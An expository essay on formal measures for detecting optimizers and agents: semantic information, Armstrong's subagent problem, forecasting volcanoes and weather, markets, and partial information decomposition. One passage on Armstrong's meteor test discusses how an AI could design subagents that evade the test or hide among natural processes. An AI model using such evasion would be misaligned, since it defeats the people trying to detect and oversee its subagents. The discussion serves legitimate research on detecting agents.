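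Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate the procedure with rocks, hurricanes and birds that store food. Swapping rocks between fields makes them no more likely to crumble within a year, because rocks change slowly wherever they are. A hurricane would die without heat flowing from a warm sea to cool air, but moving hurricanes around the summertime Caribbean leaves them in much the same condition an hour later, because any warm sea will do. The information that rocks and hurricanes hold about their surroundings therefore has a low value. A bird that stores food remembers where it hid the food in one particular forest. In a random forest it can't find its food and is more likely to die within the year, so its information has a high value.

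A system may also have a lot of information that it doesn't need. If an animal knows which of two places contains food and has 1,000 bits of irrelevant information about its surroundings, only 1 of its 1,001 bits is semantic. Partial scrambling separates the two kinds. It sorts the environment's states into groups and keeps only the information about which group the environment is in. The information/viability curve shows the highest viability that any grouping achieves for each amount of information kept. The amount of semantic information is the smallest amount that can be kept without changing viability.

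In the worked example, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five cells and knows which one contains food. It walks towards the food and eats once it is within one cell of it. If it goes too long without eating, it dies. The agent has log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information about the food. But it can reach food in any of the three middle cells without moving, so it only needs to know whether the food is in those cells, at the left end or at the right end. That takes 1.37 bits, which is the agent's semantic information. Scrambling all the information lowers the agent's viability by 22.1 bits. A variant that walks away from the food also has 1.37 bits of semantic information, but its information has a value of −13.7 bits.

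The figure of 22.1 bits depends heavily on how much entropy the model assigns to a dead agent. It assigns 100 bits, on the grounds that there are many more ways of being dead than alive. With scrambled information, the agent fails to reach the food 24% of the time, so if the model had assigned 1,000 bits, the same information would have been worth about ten times as much.

Acquiring information can take far less energy than the information is worth. In another of their examples, a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places, and there is time to visit only one. Not knowing where it is reduces the expected gain by half a million joules, while acquiring one bit at room temperature takes a minimum of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, measure performance entirely in energy and find that the agents that extract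 the most work from their environment have to balance prediction against forgetting.

The bird's memory is stored semantic information, which the system already has at the start. Observed semantic information is what the system picks up along the way, as when a bacterium senses a chemical gradient and swims up it. Measuring it involves leaving the starting state alone and scrambling the transfer entropy from environment to system at every step. *Semantic Information in MC* (2024) applies this measure to such a bacterium. In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026), Maurizio Magarini reported that these bacteria don't need to maximise mutual information to survive as well as possible, and that their viability is more closely related to transfer entropy.

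### A forager with a faulty sensor

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on a simulated forager in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*. The forager moves at constant speed across a square 100 units wide. The square starts with 1,000 pieces of food at random places, and food keeps appearing and decaying. The forager senses food up to 4 units away and collects any that comes within 1 unit. When it senses food, it turns towards the food once and keeps to that course until it has eaten. It starts with half a tank of fuel, each piece of food adds a tenth of a tank, and it dies when the tank is empty.

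Making the forager's sensor inaccurate scrambles its information. At noise level η, the forager's aim is off by a random angle of up to 180 × η degrees in either direction, so each sighting gives it log₂(1/η) bits about where the food is. It gets 1 bit at η = 0.5 and 0 bits at η = 1, where it sets off in a random direction. Viability is the forager's expected lifetime, estimated from 10,000 runs at each of 200 noise levels.

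Small amounts of noise made almost no difference. The forager collects everything within 1 unit of its path, so even at the limit of its range it doesn't miss food unless its aim is off by more than about 14.5 degrees. The information it needs per sighting is therefore

log₂ [π / arcsin(r/R)],

where r is the distance at which it collects food and R the distance at which it senses it. With r = 1 and R = 4, this is about 3.6 bits, which corresponds to a noise level of 0.08. Extra accuracy only saves the forager a slightly longer walk. With less than 3.6 bits it starts to miss, and its expected lifetime falls quickly. On the plateau, runs lasted about 750 time steps on average, long enough to burn 15 full tanks. At the speed used for the main results, a forager with a useless sensor would burn only 0.83 of a tank before dying.

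The threshold didn't move when Sowinski and colleagues changed the forager's speed or replaced its straight path with any of three other search patterns, which makes sense because the formula contains only the two distances. The curve also kept its shape when they used the median lifetime or other percentiles instead of the average. So the method clearly shows how much information this forager needs. But they didn't need it to find the forager, because they had already specified which part of the simulation was the agent and which signal to scramble.

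Armstrong's paperclip-fetching robot, with its hundred doors, also depends on information. The announcement of the right door contains log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. Each bit doubles the robot's chance of success, so there is no plateau here. If noise let the robot narrow the choice only to ten doors, it would have half the bits and succeed 10% of the time instead of every time.

Armstrong suggested a scale for such robots, from one with a few prepared actions, such as opening a random door, at the bottom to one that Clippy had moved into and fully controlled at the top. He suspected that this may not be enough to define a subagent. One reason is that the score depends on knowing the goal. Someone who had never heard of the paperclip would see only that the announcement affects which door the robot opens. Using viability instead of success doesn't help, because the robot survives whichever door it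 opens, so the announcement has a viability value of 0.

### Goals other than survival

Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, say that viability emerges from how an agent and its environment interact and is not a utility function imposed from outside. Kolchinsky and Wolpert are more cautious and say that the scientist chooses the viability function. That seems right, since they chose negative entropy and Sowinski and colleagues chose lifetime. Kolchinsky and Wolpert defend viability as something nearly all utility functions share, because almost any goal that takes time to achieve requires staying in existence. Similarly, Armstrong made his judge a resource gatherer because almost any goal requires resources.

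This defence doesn't cover optimizers that destroy themselves. A homing torpedo uses information about a ship's position to blow itself up, so scrambling that information would help the torpedo survive. The information's viability value is negative, as it was for the agent that walked away from food. The amount of semantic information is still positive, because it includes every bit that affects viability, for better or worse. A search for large amounts of semantic information could therefore find the torpedo, but it could also find a moth that flies into a candle.

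Redrawing the system's boundary sometimes helps. A honeybee that stings an intruder may die, but its information about the intruder protects the colony, so that information has positive value if the colony is the system. For the torpedo, the system would have to include the navy. Bartlett and colleagues also discuss the "fitness value of information", which concerns populations instead of individuals. In a changing environment, a cue's mutual information with the environment controls how much the cue can raise a population's maximum growth rate.

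An optimizer whose success doesn't affect its survival, such as the paperclip robot, is harder to find than one that destroys itself, because its viability value and its amount of semantic information are both 0. *Causal Leverage Density* (Bartlett, 2024) gives another case of important information with little connection to survival. If someone had scrambled the Buddha's early inspirations, he might have lived just as long as an ordinary prince, but the world 2,500 years later would probably look very different.

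Bartlett therefore drops viability and compares the future of the whole world with and without scrambling. The score is

D / (number of bits scrambled),

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two forecasts. D is 0 if the forecasts are identical and 1 bit if they have no outcome in common.

Dropping viability brings back the problem with the volcano. In the four-state example, suppose the goal is state 2 and the volcano is quiet. Making all four goals equally likely gives a divergence D of 0.55 bits, or 0.27 per bit scrambled. Giving the volcano an even chance of erupting gives 0.31 per bit, so the volcano ranks above the goal. The score also penalises large bodies of information. Since D can't exceed 1 bit, a million bits of text can score at most one millionth however much they change history, which would put the Buddha's teachings far below the volcano.

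Measuring how much information a system uses also doesn't show whether it uses that information well. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, 2026) study a simple task in which a controller has to respond differently to different unpredictable challenges. They prove that the controller can't succeed unless information about the challenge reaches its output. They also construct controllers with identical information profiles and opposite results, much as a thermostat wired backwards takes in the same temperature readings as a working one. To tell such controllers apart, someone has to specify what counts as success, and viability does this only for the goal of survival.

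### Searching for the best split

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest defining a system's degree of autonomous agency by a measure of semantic information, with higher scores meaning more agency. One could then find agents automatically by searching for the split between system and environment, the timescale and the starting distribution that maximise the measure. They left this search and the choice of measure to future work. *Hybrid Life* (2022) describes the connection between agents and high semantic information as a conjecture.

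Most later work applies the measure to an agent chosen in advance, such as the forager or the bacterium. Bartlett mentions searching for subsystems but also leaves it to future work. LuValle and colleagues let the observer choose the boundary and propose checking whether results hold across other plausible boundaries. The forum post *Looking for papers on general formalizations of agency* singles out the idea of an automatic detector and asks readers for work that tests such ideas in simulated worlds.

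Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank (2024), in *Exo-Daisy World*, show how quickly the search becomes difficult. Their simulated planet has black daisies that warm it by absorbing light and white daisies that cool it by reflecting light. The model has only four variables (the two daisy populations, the planet's temperature and the star's brightness), but there are 14 ways to split them into an agent and an environment. The researchers chose the daisies as the agent because this seemed the most natural split. They left out the scrambling, which they considered computationally infeasible for all but the smallest systems, so they measured the correlations between daisies and planet but did not test how those correlations affect the daisies.

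With n variables there are 2ⁿ − 2 possible splits, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Measuring the semantic information for a single split also requires comparing different groupings of the environment's states. Five states can be grouped in 52 ways, and ten in 115,975. The forager simulation took about 8,000 core-hours with one split and one kind of scrambling.

The forum post *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* proposes searching for agents by their boundaries instead of their viability, and this search faces a similar explosion. The post argues that an efficient method should be possible, because people identify agents in complex scenes fairly well. But it warns that people see agents where there are none and may miss spread-out or unfamiliar ones, which an automatic search would be most useful for finding.

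Even with unlimited computing power, the highest-scoring split might not be the right one. Ten birds with separate food stores lose ten times as much viability from scrambling as one bird does, so a search for the highest value would select the whole flock over any single bird. Dividing the value by the number of bits of information, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert do in another of their measures, would remove the flock's advantage.

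Searching over starting distributions causes a different problem, because the search can choose a distribution that matches almost any objects to their surroundings. Suppose half of a set of rocks are limestone in dry fields and the other half are granite in acidic streams, where all of them last a long time. Scrambling the pairs puts half of the limestone in the streams, where it dissolves. If a dissolved rock has 100 bits of entropy, as a dead food seeker does, the viability value is 25.5 bits, which is higher than the food seeker's score even though the rocks do nothing.

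The turntable from the four-state example shows that the measure can also pick the wrong side of a split. In the case where the controller has a fixed goal, its record of the starting position shares 2 bits with the table. Scrambling that information makes the controller turn the table by the wrong amount. If the table is the system, scrambling raises its final entropy from 0 to 2 bits, so the information is worth 2 bits to it. If the controller is the system, its record has an entropy of 2 bits with or without scrambling, so the information is worth nothing to it.

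| System | Stored semantic information | Viability value |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that walks towards food | 1.37 bits | 22.1 bits |
| Agent that walks away from food | 1.37 bits | −13.7 bits |
| Rocks matched to their surroundings | 1 bit | 25.5 bits |
| Turntable | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Controller of the turntable | 0 | 0 |

Observed semantic information avoids two of these mistakes. The rocks score 0 because their surroundings don't affect them while they stay where they are. The turntable also scores 0, because its starting position already determines where it ends up, so the controller's action adds no information. But the controller still scores 0, because misreading the table doesn't harm it.

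Viability value therefore favours the system that is kept in order, though a different system may be maintaining that order. In an animal the two are usually the same, but they can differ, as in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example of a person with an artificial pancreas. The device measures the person's blood sugar and supplies insulin, but the person, not the device, would die if its readings were scrambled.

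## Volcanoes, storms and other things that matter without optimizing

A volcano does not optimize anything, but it can still rank above an optimizer under Armstrong's criterion. In the four-state example, this happened partly because the hypothetical volcano could destroy everything. Real eruptions are less destructive, and climate scientists have measured how much knowing about one in advance would have improved their forecasts.

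### The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo

Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991 after ten weeks of warning signs. Most of the material came out in nine hours on 15 June. *The Atmospheric Impact of the 1991 Mount Pinatubo Eruption* estimates that about 17 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide reached the stratosphere, roughly three parts in a billion of the atmosphere's mass. The gas turned into a haze of sulphate particles that reflected sunlight and spread around the Earth in about three weeks. *The impact of Mount Pinatubo on world-wide temperatures* found that the eruption lowered the average surface temperature by up to 0.5 °C for some months in mid-1992.

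From 1991 to 1993, according to Self and colleagues, the haze from Mount Pinatubo's eruption had a stronger effect on the climate than greenhouse gases from human activity. So a judge in early 1991 who cared only about the global temperature in 1992 would probably have found information about the magma under Pinatubo most useful. The world's power stations, factories and governments contain many optimizers, but a forecaster could already predict most of their effect on the next year's temperature.

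In *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption*, Hansen, Lacis and colleagues (1992) used a climate model and an estimate of the volcano's haze to predict that strong cooling would begin late in 1991 and peak late in 1992. They also predicted that record warmth would return later in the decade. *Pinatubo global cooling on target*, a news item in *Science*, reports that temperatures for 1992 matched the predicted drop of about half a degree.

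But Armstrong's time slice could come before the eruption, when only someone who understood the state of the magma would know it was coming. *Impact of volcanic eruptions on CMIP6 decadal predictions* (Bilbao et al., 2024) comes close to testing the value of a message with that news. It used six systems that forecast the climate up to ten years ahead. Each system started from the observed climate at around the end of 1990 and ran ten times with Pinatubo's haze and ten times without it. The haze cooled the simulated world by at most 0.35 °C, averaged over the six systems.

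Including the haze reduced the error in maps of surface temperature by 16% for the second to fifth years. It made no detectable improvement in the first year or in years six to nine, perhaps because ordinary variations in the climate hid the effect. The value of the message also depends on what the judge wants to predict. When the forecasts left out the haze, the observed global average fell outside their range for two years after the eruption. In simulations that included the haze, the upper ocean stayed cooler for the whole decade.

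The message would have to be fairly specific. Self and colleagues explain that the amount of magma is a poor guide to the amount of gas in an eruption like this one. Pinatubo released about five cubic kilometres of magma, but the sulphur dissolved in it could not account for the cloud. Most of the cloud probably came from a separate fluid rich in water and sulphur. This fluid was therefore the most valuable region inside the volcano to know about for predicting the climate.

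Information about a volcanic eruption can make a climate forecast worse. *Volcanic forcing degrades multiyear-to-decadal prediction skill in the tropical Pacific* (Wu, Yeager and colleagues, 2023) compares two sets of forecasts for 1954 to 2015, one with volcanic eruptions and one without. After the long-term warming trend was removed, including the eruptions lowered the correlation between forecast and observed temperatures in parts of the tropical Pacific by up to 0.3 for the first five years and up to 0.8 for the next five. The model predicted that large eruptions would cool the region, but the region was unusually warm after all three of the largest ones.

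This is consistent with Good's proof that free information can't hurt an ideal decision-maker, because the proof assumes that the decision-maker updates correctly, and a forecaster with a faulty model doesn't. The result may also have been bad luck, since three eruptions are a small sample and the warmth may have had nothing to do with them. When Wu and colleagues left the warming trend in, the eruptions made little difference almost anywhere, because the trend dominated. Over longer horizons, then, the people burning fuel again matter more than the volcano.

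Nobody can yet reliably predict large eruptions years ahead, so official climate forecasts leave them out. Sospedra-Alfonso, Merryfield and colleagues (2024), in *Decadal prediction centers prepare for a major volcanic eruption*, say that another eruption like Pinatubo's would invalidate those forecasts. They describe how eight forecasting centres practised for this by rerunning their predictions for 2022–2026 with an imaginary eruption in April 2022.

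### Where forecasters send their aircraft

Weather forecasters use the value of information to choose which regions of the atmosphere to measure. Every forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which is often least certain over the oceans, where there are few instruments. Since 1997, aircraft have dropped measuring devices into areas where new data should most improve a particular forecast. Meteorologists call these measurements targeted observations. *A Comparison of ETKF Targeting Guidance with ECMWF and NRL TE-SVs Targeting* compares two ways of choosing the areas.

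One way is to look for the small errors that will grow fastest. If e is a small error in the starting state, a two-day forecast turns it into an error of about Me, where M is a matrix that represents two days of weather. Let P keep only the part of the error that lies over the area of interest, such as North America. The method then finds the errors that maximise

‖PMe‖² / ‖e‖²,

where the size of an error is usually measured by its energy. The best few solutions are the leading singular vectors of PM. The target area is wherever these errors are concentrated at the start.

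The other way uses an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. Suppose the runs with lower pressure at one spot in the Pacific also tend to bring more rain to Seattle two days later. Measuring the pressure at that spot should then improve the forecast for Seattle. In the simplest case, a measurement of x reduces the variance of a forecast quantity f by

cov(x,f)² / (var(x) + r),

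where r is the variance of the instrument's error. If x and f both have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, a perfect instrument removes 64% of the variance in f. An instrument with r = 1 removes 32%. A method called the ensemble transform Kalman filter extends this idea to whole sets of measurements.

These methods roughly match the two halves of Armstrong's criterion. Singular vectors show where a small change would have the largest effect, and ensembles show where a measurement would be most informative. The two methods can identify different places, because singular vectors based on energy don't account for how well forecasters already know the conditions in each place.

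The first field campaigns, from 1997 to 2003, usually improved forecasts, but only slightly on average. In many cases the aircraft missed much of the target area, and nobody had properly compared target areas with randomly chosen ones. Buizza and colleagues (2007), in *The value of targeted observations*, therefore ran data-denial experiments on 183 cases, repeating past forecasts with some observations left out. Each target area consisted of the 100 ocean grid points that stood out most in the ten leading singular vectors, and each random area was the same size.

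| Observations already available over the Pacific | Change tested | Target area | Random area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Adding the area's observations | 27.5% less error | 15.7% less error |
| All the usual ones | Removing the area's observations | 4.0% more error | 0.5% more error |

The figures are for two-day forecasts over North America in the winter of 2003–04. Observations in the target area are worth much less when satellites and other instruments already cover the ocean, as expected if returns diminish. But choosing the right area then makes a larger relative difference, because observations in the target area are worth eight times as much as those in a random area, compared with less than twice as much over an otherwise unobserved ocean.

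The best area to observe also moves. With no other data over the ocean, observing the same average target area every day reduced the error by 20.9%, while recalculating the area each time reduced it by 27.5%. The benefit began to fade after the third day, when the air affected by the observations had moved beyond North America.

Later work has found similar results. Majumdar (2016), in *A Review of Targeted Observations*, reports that outside the tropics, targeted observations typically reduced forecast errors by less than 10% on average. In the tropics, they usually improved forecasts of cyclone paths. *Evaluation of GFSv16 for near real time data impact studies* examines flights into atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain to the US west coast. Data from the flights improved rain forecasts for the stronger rivers in winter 2022, but results for water vapour transport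 were mixed. *Targeted observations based on sensitive areas identified by CNOP* reports that targeting also helped in the ocean. In a 2019 field campaign, observing the sensitive areas doubled the benefit of new data for predicting ocean temperatures.

After the event, forecasters can score how important each observation was. *Forecast-Ensemble-Based Active Binary-Threshold Query Design for Interval Data Assimilation* (2026) describes methods that do this by estimating how much each observation changed the error of a forecast.

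Perfect knowledge of the starting state might be worth much more than any flight. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) cites an experiment in which Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to trace forecast errors back to the starting state. Correcting that state reduced the error of ten-day forecasts by 86%. The corrections depend on knowing how the weather turned out, so they couldn't have helped at the time, and some may make up for faults in the model. Still, they suggest a judge who could see the whole time slice would find much worth reporting in the atmosphere.

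None of the areas these methods choose contains anything with a goal. For example, the most valuable place for an aircraft to take measurements over the Pacific is a region of unstable air.

### Instability and leverage

Storms and volcanoes score highly for the same reason, which is that they turn small differences into large ones. The simplest unstable system is a quantity x that grows in proportion to itself:

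dx/dt = λx, so x(T) = g·x(0), with g = e^(λT).

If someone changes the starting value by 1, the value at the horizon changes by g. Knowing the starting value is worth

½ log₂(1 + g²σ²/s²) bits,

where σ is the forecaster's initial uncertainty about x and s is the size of the random errors in the final value, with both following normal distributions. The growth factor g appears in both results, so instability raises the value of change and the value of information together.

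Suppose σ and s are equal. If x doubles every day, g is 8 after three days, and knowing the starting value gives 3.01 bits. Knowing it gives 0.5 bits if x stays constant, and only 0.011 bits if x halves every day, as it might under a controller.

The atmosphere can be unstable without every part of it being important. *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate* (2026) notes that the fastest error growth can be concentrated in a few of the enormous number of possible patterns of change. This is why it can be worth sending an aircraft to one patch of ocean.

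The state of unstable air and the goal in a robot's memory are each valuable to know and to change. But a competent robot cancels most disturbances other than changes to its goal, while unstable air amplifies disturbances.

Armstrong suggested adding noise to his definition, but this removes only some of the false positives. Noise throughout the atmosphere would swamp the effect of a nudge in any one place over several weeks, but not over two days, since the target areas were worth observing in the real atmosphere, which is already noisy. Adding noise would help even less with Pinatubo, because no gust of wind would have prevented the eruption.

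Limiting the judge to a few bit flips works better for excluding volcanoes. A short message can convey that Pinatubo is about to release 17 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, but preventing the release would probably mean altering an enormous amount of rock, magma or gas, unless the volcano were so close to its threshold that a tiny change would delay it. A hostile AI, by contrast, might be easy both to describe and to redirect. The limit doesn't exclude every natural hazard, because a small push could be enough to move a boulder balanced above a village.

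### Diverting the meteor

Armstrong's best idea for defining subagents, in *The subagent problem is really hard*, offers a more general way to separate these cases. If a meteor were about to hit and change the future, a reactive intelligence that cared about the outcome would divert it, and the future would continue much as before, whereas a heap of rocks would not divert it. We can therefore test a region by disturbing its surroundings and seeing whether it restores the outcome.

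A fleet of aircraft could spread sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere to cool the Earth by 0.35 °C. Knowing about the fleet could be as useful for predicting the temperature as knowing about Pinatubo was. If someone filtered out half of the gas, the fleet's operators would notice that the cooling was too weak and send more flights. They could also send more if El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, raised the global temperature. Pinatubo would have released the same amount of gas in either case.

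A volcano passes disturbances on or is unaffected by them, and a developing storm often amplifies them. The measures in earlier sections that do not count the volcano as an optimizer also depend on how a system responds, or on how its information helps it.

| Measure | Does it pick out a volcano about to erupt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Yes | The state of the magma changes the forecast |
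| Value of change | Yes, if large changes are allowed | Preventing the eruption changes the climate |
| Effective information | Yes | It treats erupting and staying quiet as equally likely |
| Yudkowsky's optimization power | Only for a suitable preference | An eruption scores highly if ash ranks first |
| Convergence | Depends on the description | "Ash" can be one outcome or countless different ash clouds |
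| Semantic information | Probably not | Like the hurricane, the volcano would last about as long after scrambling |
| Op, the freezing test | No | The volcano doesn't counteract disturbances, so freezing it removes no compensation |
| Adaptation, as in *Discovering Agents* | No | The magma wouldn't behave differently if eruptions had different effects |

Op uses very small nudges, so a thermostat can score well by repeating a simple response. The meteor test measures planning as well as compensation, because diverting a meteor requires noticing something unusual, predicting where it will go and finding a way to stop it.

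One of Armstrong's two objections to his own test is that an AI could program its subagents not to react in the required way. An aircraft fleet, for example, could follow a fixed schedule and carry so much spare gas that ordinary losses wouldn't matter.

A subagent that evades the test this way exposes itself to real dangers. If the test takes place in a hypothetical copy of the world, the subagent can't tell a test meteor from a real one, so it has to let real ones hit too. The more kinds of disturbance the test includes, the more real dangers a subagent must ignore to pass as a rock. But meteors are rare, so an AI might accept the risk if the definition mentioned only meteors.

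The second objection is that a hidden agent could make the test give the wrong answer. Suppose someone filters Pinatubo's gas and a hidden fleet makes up the shortfall. The cooling returns to its original level, and the volcano appears to have compensated. Freezing the volcano would show that it had not, since the hidden fleet would still respond. It is harder to correct the opposite mistake of overlooking a real optimizer. If a hidden rival removes all the extra gas that a visible fleet spreads, the fleet seems to achieve nothing whether it is frozen or free. A tester would have to freeze the rival too, without knowing that it exists.

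### Things that recover without a goal

Some systems compensate passively. A ball in a valley returns to the bottom after a push, and the Earth's climate did something similar after Pinatubo erupted. In Bilbao and colleagues' simulations, the average surface temperature recovered about five years after the eruption. If a tester counted the eruption as the disturbance and checked the temperature ten years later, the climate would pass the test.

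The climate recovered because the haze disappeared. A cooler Earth gives off less heat, so once sunlight returns to its usual strength, the planet takes in more energy than it loses and warms again. If the haze had stayed, the Earth would have settled at a lower temperature. A steady disturbance therefore distinguishes the climate from an integral controller, but not from a proportional one such as the steam governor.

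Another approach is to block the usual way back. A wall across the slope stops a ball, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can carry it around the wall. If someone then closes that route too, the robot may dig a tunnel or ask for help. A tester could try many kinds of disturbance and grade a system by how many it overcomes and how different they are.

Simple optimizers would score low. The thermostat copes with cold nights and open windows but not with an empty fuel tank, so it would score closer to the ball than to the robot. The choice of disturbances also decides which systems count as optimizers. A test that used only pushes would count the ball as an optimizer, while a meteor would rule out the ball and the climate, but also the thermostat, the mouse and every other optimizer that can't divert one.

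## Markets and other optimizers with no single location

A market for tin would pass a version of the meteor test. If a flood closes a mine, other mines produce more, some buyers switch to other metals, and most factories that need tin still get it. But this response doesn't come from any one place. A search that ranks regions one at a time could score every miner, dealer and factory as unimportant, although together they decide where the tin goes.

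### Whether a market is an optimizer

The best-known argument that markets optimize comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Suppose tin becomes scarce because a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it. People who use tin don't need to know which. The price rises, they use less, and the effect spreads to substitutes for tin and then to substitutes for those substitutes. Hayek argues that this produces the solution that a single mind with all the information might have reached.

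A market can maximize the total gain from trade, as a small example shows. Three factories would pay up to 10, 8 and 5 for a tonne of tin, and three mines can each produce one tonne, at costs of 3, 6 and 9. At a price of 7, two factories want to buy and two mines want to sell. The tin is worth 18 to the buyers and costs 9 to produce, so the total gain is 9. No other arrangement does better, since a single trade gains at most 7 and three trades gain 5. If the cheapest mine closes, supply matches demand only at a price between 8 and 9. The factory that would pay 8 drops out, the one that would pay 10 still gets its tonne, and the total gain is 4, which is again the highest possible. Nobody has calculated these totals, and the factory that drops out needs to know only the price.

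Markets also compensate for disturbances. Hayek attributes the steady flow of goods to constant adjustments, such as "B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver".

However, nobody in the tin market is trying to maximise the total gain. Hayek stresses that only individuals know how important their ends are, and that no single mind ever has all the data. An observer who says the market maximises total gain is assigning it a goal, as one could to a rock. This goal is less arbitrary than the rock's, because the observer can calculate the maximum gain from the buyers' values and the sellers' costs before trading starts, then compare the result with it. But total gain measures value by willingness to pay, so a rich person's whim can count for more than a poor person's need, and the same market would not maximise welfare by another measure.

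*Theory of Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert, 2003) distinguishes the private utility each agent pursues from a "world utility" that rates the whole system. The system is "factored" if any change an agent could make alone raises its private utility exactly when it raises the world utility. At an equilibrium of a factored system, no agent can raise the world utility by acting alone, but several might do so together. For example, two railways with an outdated gauge may each lose by switching alone, though both would gain by switching together. A factory whose smoke ruins crops breaks the condition, because extra output can raise its profit while lowering the world utility. Wolpert's theory takes the world utility as given, so it can show whether a market serves a particular goal but not whether the market has a goal.

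A market steers many starting situations towards a narrow set of outcomes, where supply matches demand. Like the steam governor, it holds a relationship constant while the quantities change. That is enough to make it an optimizer in the broad sense, but not an agent with its own goal.

### Solving for the price in one step

Definitions based on convergence, such as Flint's, suit a market that finds its price by trial and error. Suppose buyers want 100 − 4p tonnes at price p and sellers offer 6p, so supply matches demand at a price of 10. If dealers keep raising the price by a twentieth of any shortage, or lowering it by a twentieth of any surplus, each step halves the distance to 10. If someone pushes the price up to 12, it falls to 11, then 10.5, and so on.

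An auctioneer could instead collect all the orders and solve 100 − 4p = 6p directly. In a forum discussion, two participants disagreed about whether Flint's definition covers such cases. One pointed out that a program that finds a minimum by algebra has no initial guess to compare with its answer, and suggested that markets do something similar. The other replied that the computer still starts in some physical state and moves through others until it holds the answer. The first then objected that the starting states might not include the target states, in which case the target would not be a smaller part of the original set.

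The reply works if one counts every value the memory for the answer might hold at the start. It could hold any number, and it always ends up holding 10. But if someone changes the answer to 12 after the calculation, nothing changes it back. A single auction therefore narrows the possible outcomes but doesn't recover from every disturbance. This matters less for most real markets because they repeat the calculation. For example, a stock exchange that sets its opening price by auction calculates a new one every trading day.

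Demski's post *Selection vs Control* draws a related distinction between selection, which compares candidates and chooses among them, and control, which acts on the one world that exists. Markets do some of both. A dealer can compare many offers before accepting one, but the market as a whole can try only one allocation at a time.

### How spreading lowers the scores

Voting is a simple way to spread a decision over many parts. Suppose three people vote independently, each equally likely to choose A or B, and the majority wins. Learning that one person chose A raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 75%, since A now loses only if both of the others choose B. This reduces the uncertainty about the result from 1 bit to 0.81 bits, so one vote provides 0.19 bits of information. With 101 voters, learning one vote moves the chance only from 50% to 54%, which provides about 0.005 bits, although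 all the votes together still determine the result.

The separate scores add up to less than the full bit, totaling 0.57 bits for three voters and about 0.46 for 101 or more. The rest of the information exists only in combinations of votes. Someone who learns the three votes one at a time gains 0.19 bits, then 0.31, then 0.5, so returns increase, whereas greedy search needs them to diminish. With 101 voters, learning half the votes gives only about 0.28 bits.

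Suppose the vote chooses between two goals for the turntable's controller, and the volcano still has a 1% chance of erupting. The volcano carries 0.081 bits, more than any single vote carries when there are seven or more voters.

As the number of voters grows, the value of changing one vote falls more slowly than the information that vote carries. Reversing one vote changes the result half the time with three voters and about 8% of the time with 101. In a large electorate, quadrupling the number of voters halves this chance but divides the information in each vote by four.

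| How the parts determine the result | Bits from one part | Bits from all parts | Chance that changing one part changes the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part decides | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Majority of 3 independent votes | 0.19 | 1 | 50% |
| Majority of 101 independent votes | 0.005 | 1 | 8% |
| Exclusive-or of 2 inputs | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Majority of 3 identical copies | 1 | 1 | 0% |

An exclusive-or works like a lamp that is on when exactly one of its two switches is up. A judge that reads one part at a time finds neither input, but a judge that can flip a single bit finds both. When the parts are identical copies, the judge that reads them finds the copies and the judge that flips a single bit finds none.

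### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced partial information decomposition to tell such cases apart. It divides what two regions reveal about the future into four amounts:

I(X₁,X₂;F) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S.

R is redundant information, which either region provides alone. U₁ and U₂ are unique information, which only the first or only the second region provides, respectively. S is synergistic information, which the regions provide only together. The first region alone scores R + U₁, and the second scores R + U₂. Two perfect copies have 1 bit of redundant information and an exclusive-or has 1 bit of synergistic information, with all other terms zero in both cases. The decomposition can therefore show that a region with a low score matters in combination, or that a region with a high score duplicates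 another.

Mutual information supplies only three equations for the four unknowns, so someone has to define redundancy separately. Williams and Beer take, for each possible outcome, the smallest amount of information that any one region provides about it, and then average over the outcomes. For two of the three votes, this gives 0.19 bits of redundant information, no unique information and 0.31 bits of synergy. But the votes are independent, so one could also argue that they share no information. Each would then have 0.19 bits of unique information and the synergy would be 0.12 bits, which also satisfies the equations.

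A standard objection to Williams and Beer's original measure is that it finds redundancy and synergy between two independent bits when the target consists of both. Suppose two thermostats on separate floors are each independently set to 18 or 20 degrees with equal probability, and a forecaster wants to predict both temperatures. The measure gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, although neither thermostat's setting reveals anything about the other floor. Crediting each thermostat with 1 bit of unique information seems more natural. Someone using the original measure to locate optimizers could mistake two separate optimizers for one spread over two floors.

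*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 19 approaches and finds no consensus on which is best. More research won't remove all of the disagreement, because *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) proves that three reasonable requirements conflict: that no component is negative, that relabelling the outcomes changes nothing, and that the redundancy about a two-part future can be worked out one part at a time. Any two of these can hold together, so a researcher has to give up only one.

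The difficulties grow with the number of regions. In *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025) give an explicit formula for two regions that meets all their own requirements. They also prove that with more than three regions, no decomposition with the original structure can be consistent for all subsets. The number of components rises from 4 for two regions to 18 for three, 166 for four and 7,579 for five, so nobody could apply the full method to a market with thousands of traders.

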